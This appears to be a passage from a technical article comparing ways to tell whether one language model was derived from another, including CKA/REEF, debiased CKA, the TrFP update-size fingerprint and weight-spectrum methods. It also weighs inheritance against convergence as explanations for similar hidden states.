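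| Inputs | Lowest CKA with an unrelated model | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, factual questions | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| ConfAIde, privacy | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| ToxiGen, toxic language | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| SST2, film reviews | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Later studies treat a REEF score of 0.5 or more as a sign of common origin. By that rule, all seven unrelated models would count as descendants of Llama-2-7B on film reviews but none would on TruthfulQA, so someone could support a false accusation by choosing the dataset.

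Even on TruthfulQA, the low scores seem specific to Llama-2-7B. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* also compared that model with unrelated ones on TruthfulQA and got scores of 0.13 to 0.18. But when Tang and colleagues applied the method to 14 newer models, using the same dataset, layer and number of samples, unrelated pairs averaged 0.718.

One possible explanation is that a few inputs or dimensions with very large values dominate Llama-2-7B's hidden states on these questions. Its descendants would inherit these outliers and score near 1, while other models would score low. None of these studies tested this explanation. If it is right, the clear gap in the original experiment comes from inheriting a few outliers rather than the way the model organises information.

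CKA can also fail to detect that one model was derived from another. In *Spectral Signatures*, one instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-7B had a CKA of 0.14 with its base, no higher than the unrelated models had.

### Seven families with no common base

Debiased CKA is a fairer test of whether scores reflect real structure. Tang and colleagues used it to compare seven models, none of which was derived from another: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. They recorded the last token's hidden state at each layer for 200 TruthfulQA samples.

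All 21 pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained by different companies, scored 0.774. Small-sample bias doesn't explain the agreement, and shared weights can't explain it either.

With random weights in the same seven architectures, the average fell to 0.46, and most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54. Random networks can still agree because some inputs are more alike than others. Two questions that share most of their words tend to have similar hidden states in any transformer, trained or not.

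Training therefore raised the average by 0.23. Tang and colleagues attribute the increase to similar data, objectives and tasks, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three factors. The models are also not independent samples, because their developers all drew heavily on public web text and three of the seven models come from the Qwen team.

### Base and instruct versions

To test whether related models score higher, Tang and colleagues added the instruction-tuned version of each model. This gave seven related pairs and 84 unrelated ones, which they compared at layer 18.

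| Measure | Average of related pairs | Average of unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

Related pairs scored higher on average than other pairs, but the two ranges overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a debiased score of 0.674 with its own instruct version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, so using the higher score to identify its closest relative would have given the wrong answer.

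The average difference of 0.155 also may not come entirely from shared weights. A base model and its instruct version have the same tokeniser, width and number of layers. Most unrelated pairs differ in at least one of these, and comparing them at a fixed layer number can lower their measured similarity. Layer 18 is almost two thirds of the way through Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, but less than 40 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. Matching layers by relative depth might remove some of the difference between related and unrelated pairs.

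A better control would be a second model that the same developer trained on the same data, starting from different random weights. The nearest example here is Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which differ in size but probably had much the same training data. They scored 0.798 in the comparison across layers, almost exactly the average for related pairs at layer 18. One pair measured slightly differently isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that a shared training recipe can produce as much agreement as inherited weights.

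### Why separately trained models might agree

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis argues that capable models converge because they all represent the same world. On this view, a photograph, its English caption and a Polish translation of the caption all come from the same underlying facts. A model that predicts any of them well has to recover some of those facts.

Doshi and colleagues turned this idea into a testable theory. They assume that sentences come from a hidden hierarchy, with meaning at the top and vocabulary and local grammar at the bottom. Languages share the upper levels and differ in the lower ones.

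The artificial languages from their readout-transfer experiment make this hierarchy explicit. A sentence starts as a single hidden symbol, which expands into two symbols by one of four rules. Each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 words. A sentence and its translation share the upper part of this tree, and the researchers expand the lower rounds using each language's own rules and symbols.

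In such a language, there is an exact best method for predicting the next word, called belief propagation. It works in two stages:

- From the words so far, it estimates the hidden symbols one level up, then uses those estimates to work out the level above, and so on towards the top.
- It then works back down to the position of the next word, turning its estimates of the upper symbols into probabilities for the lower ones and finally for the word itself.

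If each layer of a network carries out one step of this method, the early and late layers handle symbols that belong to one language, and the middle layers handle symbols that both languages share. The representations of a sentence and its translation should then be most alike in the middle layers. They shouldn't match perfectly even there, because the network still has to carry the language-specific details needed to predict the next word.

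Doshi and colleagues found similar neighbourhoods in the middle layers of their transformers, which fits this prediction. Agreement was weaker when the languages shared fewer levels. It grew with the amount of training data because, according to the theory, networks learn the lowest rules first, and one trained on too little data never reaches the levels that the languages share. This would explain why more capable models agree more.

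Their most important experiment on the origin of agreement used two transformers with different random starting weights, one trained only on the first language and the other only on the second. In the middle layers, a sentence in one model and its translation in the other still had similar neighbourhoods. The models could not have inherited this agreement, so it must have come from the structure of the data.

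Much of a layer's hidden state is left over from earlier layers. According to the theory, removing the part that a linear map can predict from the previous layer should leave the newly computed, more abstract part, which should be more alike across languages. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, removing that part increased the agreement between the representations of English sentences and those of their Polish or Romanian translations at most layers.

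This test supports the theory's account of what layers compute. But it compares two languages inside one model, so it isn't evidence that separate language models converge. The researchers designed the artificial languages to share their upper levels, and it is still an assumption that text and images share such a hierarchy.

### Agreement in denser datasets

Doshi and colleagues cite a challenge from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026), which examines convergence between image and text models at a larger scale. In that study, neighbourhood overlap falls as datasets become denser. This could mean that models agree only on coarse categories, which are enough to identify an input's neighbours when the dataset is small.

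To see how much the number of inputs can matter, suppose two models sort inputs into the same 100 equal groups but arrange them at random within each group.

| Inputs | Inputs per group | Expected overlap, *k* = 10 | Chance overlap | Information imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The models share exactly the same structure in both rows, yet the overlap drops from 0.53 to 0.01, while staying at about 100 times the chance level. Information imbalance doesn't change, because it divides a neighbour's rank by the number of inputs. Doshi and colleagues rely mainly on information imbalance and note this weakness of neighbourhood overlap.

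Overlap can therefore fall even when models have converged, though in this example they agree only on the groups and on nothing finer. Comparing overlap on sparse and dense data could also help to distinguish inheritance from convergence. If a derived model has inherited its base's fine distinctions, its overlap with the base should fall less on dense data than the overlap between unrelated models that agree only on broad categories.

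### Comparing the sizes of updates

Tang and colleagues looked for a property of hidden states that is more specific to a model's origin. Two models may reach similar representations by different steps, so they measured how much each layer changes the hidden state. If *h*(*l*) is an input's hidden state when it enters layer *l*, the update is

*d*(*l*) = *h*(*l* + 1) − *h*(*l*)

Directions aren't comparable between unrelated models, so the method, TrFP, uses only lengths. For each input and layer, it records three numbers:

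- the relative size of the update, ρ(*l*) = ‖*d*(*l*)‖ / ‖*h*(*l*)‖
- the change in relative size since the previous layer, ρ(*l*) − ρ(*l* − 1)
- the total distance from the starting point, ‖*h*(*l* + 1) − *h*(0)‖

It then subtracts each layer's average over all inputs from the three numbers and rescales them so that none dominates. The results show which inputs a layer changes more than usual. The final score is the cosine between the two models' sets of three numbers, averaged over inputs and layers.

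The researchers tested this on 56 models from the seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. They compared it with REEF and two weight-based methods, PCS and ICS. PCS takes the cosine between the models' weights, and ICS compares combinations of weight matrices that stay the same when the dimensions are reordered. A pair counts as related if it scores at least 0.5.

| Method | Related pairs, mean | Unrelated pairs, mean | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs rejected |
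|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS, weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS, weights | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF, hidden states | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP, sizes of updates | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

REEF failed to reject any unrelated pairs because its cut-off of 0.5 is too low for these models. In the *SELF* study, Zhang and colleagues found that REEF scored related pairs higher than unrelated ones about 88 per cent of the time on a separate benchmark of 65 models. CKA carries some information about origin, but much less than the other methods.

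The sizes of updates also persisted through long further training. CodeLlama and Llemma, descendants of Llama-2-7B trained on 500 and 700 billion more tokens, both scored above 0.999 when compared with it.

These results may be compatible with those of Doshi and colleagues, because the two studies measured different properties of what a layer adds. TrFP records how large the update is for each input, and this distinguished unrelated models. Doshi and colleagues found that languages look more alike when compared by which inputs have similar new content. Models could compute much the same information while differing in how strongly each layer writes it into the hidden state.

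Unrelated pairs still averaged 0.248 on TrFP, so some of the pattern may be common to all models. Shuffling one model's inputs would show how much of that figure is real agreement. The score also depends on which inputs are used. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a copy to lower its score on inputs the attacker knew. The score fell towards −1 on those inputs but stayed above 0.5 on inputs the attacker hadn't seen.

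### Why weights can reveal a common origin

Training rewards a model for its predictions, and many different sets of weights give equally good predictions. The set a model ends up with depends on its random starting point and the details of its training. Training can therefore push two models to organise text in the same way without pushing them towards the same weights.

Chance agreement is also much less likely in weights than in hidden states. The cosine between two random vectors with seven billion entries is typically about 1/√(7 × 10⁹), or 0.00001. Unrelated models have a higher average, 0.034, perhaps because a few kinds of weight are positive in every model, but related models average 0.906. CodeLlama's weights had a cosine of 0.53 with those of Llama-2-7B after 500 billion tokens of further training.

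A low cosine between two models' weights is weaker evidence about their ancestry than a high one. When Tang and colleagues reordered the hidden dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the model computed the same function, but its weights had a cosine of only 0.04 with the original's. Comparing the spectra of the weight matrices avoids this problem, because reordering doesn't change them.

In *SELF*, Zhang and colleagues use the query and key matrices of each attention step, *W*_Q and *W*_K. Someone who wants to disguise a model can multiply the first by any invertible matrix *C* and the second by the inverse of *C*ᵀ. The individual matrices change, but their product doesn't:

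(*W*_Q *C*)(*W*_K (*C*ᵀ)⁻¹)ᵀ = *W*_Q *C* *C*⁻¹ *W*_Kᵀ = *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ

Reordering the hidden dimensions rearranges the rows and columns of this product, which leaves its singular values unchanged. Fine-tuning does change them, but only within a limit. If training adds Δ*M* to a matrix *M*, Weyl's inequality states that

|σᵢ(*M* + Δ*M*) − σᵢ(*M*)| ≤ ‖Δ*M*‖₂

where ‖Δ*M*‖₂ is the largest factor by which Δ*M* stretches any direction. A small update therefore can't move any singular value far.

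The researchers took the 256 largest singular values from each of the first eight layers, added a similar set of eigenvalues, and measured the distance between two models' lists. The distance from Llama-2-7B was 0.8 for its chat version, 12.7 for both CodeLlama and Llemma, and 34.5 for Mistral-7B, the closest unrelated model. With a cut-off of 24, the method classified 99.6 per cent of cases correctly in the benchmark of 65 models. This figure is slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on that benchmark, but accuracy stayed above 99 per cent for any cut-off from 22 to 26.

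This result depended on the early layers. In comparisons using only the last eight layers, some unrelated models were closer together than some related ones. This fits the finding that fine-tuning usually changes the hidden states of late layers most.

*Spectral Signatures* reduces each weight matrix *W* to one number, the estimated exponent of a power law for the larger eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*. To compare two models, the method ranks each model's layers by exponent for each of the seven types of weight matrix in a typical transformer layer, then correlates the two models' rankings. Using the average correlation, it assigned 126 of 128 derived models to the correct one of eight bases.

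Choosing the best match among known bases is easier than deciding whether two models are related at all. Fine-tuned descendants of Llama-2-7B had similarity scores of at least 0.97 with it, while unrelated models scored between 0.60 and 0.92. The highest-scoring unrelated model was the original Llama-7B, which Meta trained separately. EvoLLM-JP scored only 0.80 to 0.87 with the three models it was merged from. If the cut-off were low enough to count those three as related to EvoLLM-JP, the two Llama models would also count as related.

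The exponents also don't retain a trace of the random starting weights. They are nearly uniform across layers before training and settle into their lasting pattern after about 16,000 steps. Two models with similar architectures and training recipes might therefore develop similar patterns, which could explain the high score between Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B. To test this, researchers would need to train the same model twice from different random weights.

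Even conclusive evidence from weights shows only that two models share an origin. For most multimodal models this is already known, because their developers name the base they started from. We still don't know how much of the agreement between the two models' hidden states depends on that shared origin.

### Dividing the score between explanations

The averages from Tang and colleagues allow a rough division of the score for related pairs. Networks with random weights averaged 0.46, unrelated trained models 0.646, and related models 0.801.

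| Possible source | Calculation | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and inputs | random weights | 0.460 |
| Convergence through training | 0.646 − 0.460 | 0.186 |
| Inheritance | 0.801 − 0.646 | 0.155 |

On this reading, a little under a fifth of the score comes from inheritance. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the average for random networks covers all layers while the other two are for layer 18. If the all-layer average of 0.69 replaces 0.646, convergence contributes 0.23 and inheritance only 0.11.

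A more basic problem is that the three sources don't simply add. CKA is a cosine between two tables of inner products, and a shared pattern raises it by an amount that depends on what else the tables contain. Suppose that each table is a sum of equally strong, non-overlapping patterns:

- If two models share one pattern and each has one of its own, CKA is 1/2.
- If they share two patterns and each has one of its own, CKA is 2/3.
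- If one model also inherits the other's remaining pattern, CKA is 1.

If the two shared patterns come from architecture and convergence, whichever is counted first accounts for 0.50 of the score and the other for only 0.17. Inheritance, counted last, adds 0.33. If inheritance were counted first, it would make the tables identical and account for the whole score. Any division of the score therefore depends on the order in which the three causes are counted, and that order is arbitrary.

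A derived model inherits everything its base had learned, including structure that an unrelated model would have learned anyway. Either inheritance or convergence is enough to explain agreement on that structure. Subtracting the score of unrelated models removes this common part, so the 0.155 is an estimate of what shared weights add beyond convergence, not of everything the derived model inherited.

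The 0.46 agreement between random networks may not persist in trained ones. Training can replace the arrangement that random weights produce, and the trained models may agree for other reasons.

For Qwen3-1.7B alone, the subtraction gives a negative result. The model scores 0.674 with its instruct version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B, a difference of −0.011. Inheritance can't have made a negative contribution. Instruction tuning changed the model enough to lower the score to the level that unrelated models reach by convergence.

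Researchers could measure the effect of shared weights without dividing a similarity score between inheritance and convergence. They would train two base models with the same architecture, data and training recipe but different random initial weights, build a multimodal model on one of them, and compare its representations of text with those of both base models. If it agreed more with its parent than with the other base model, and the difference exceeded the normal variation between runs, shared weights would be the cause.
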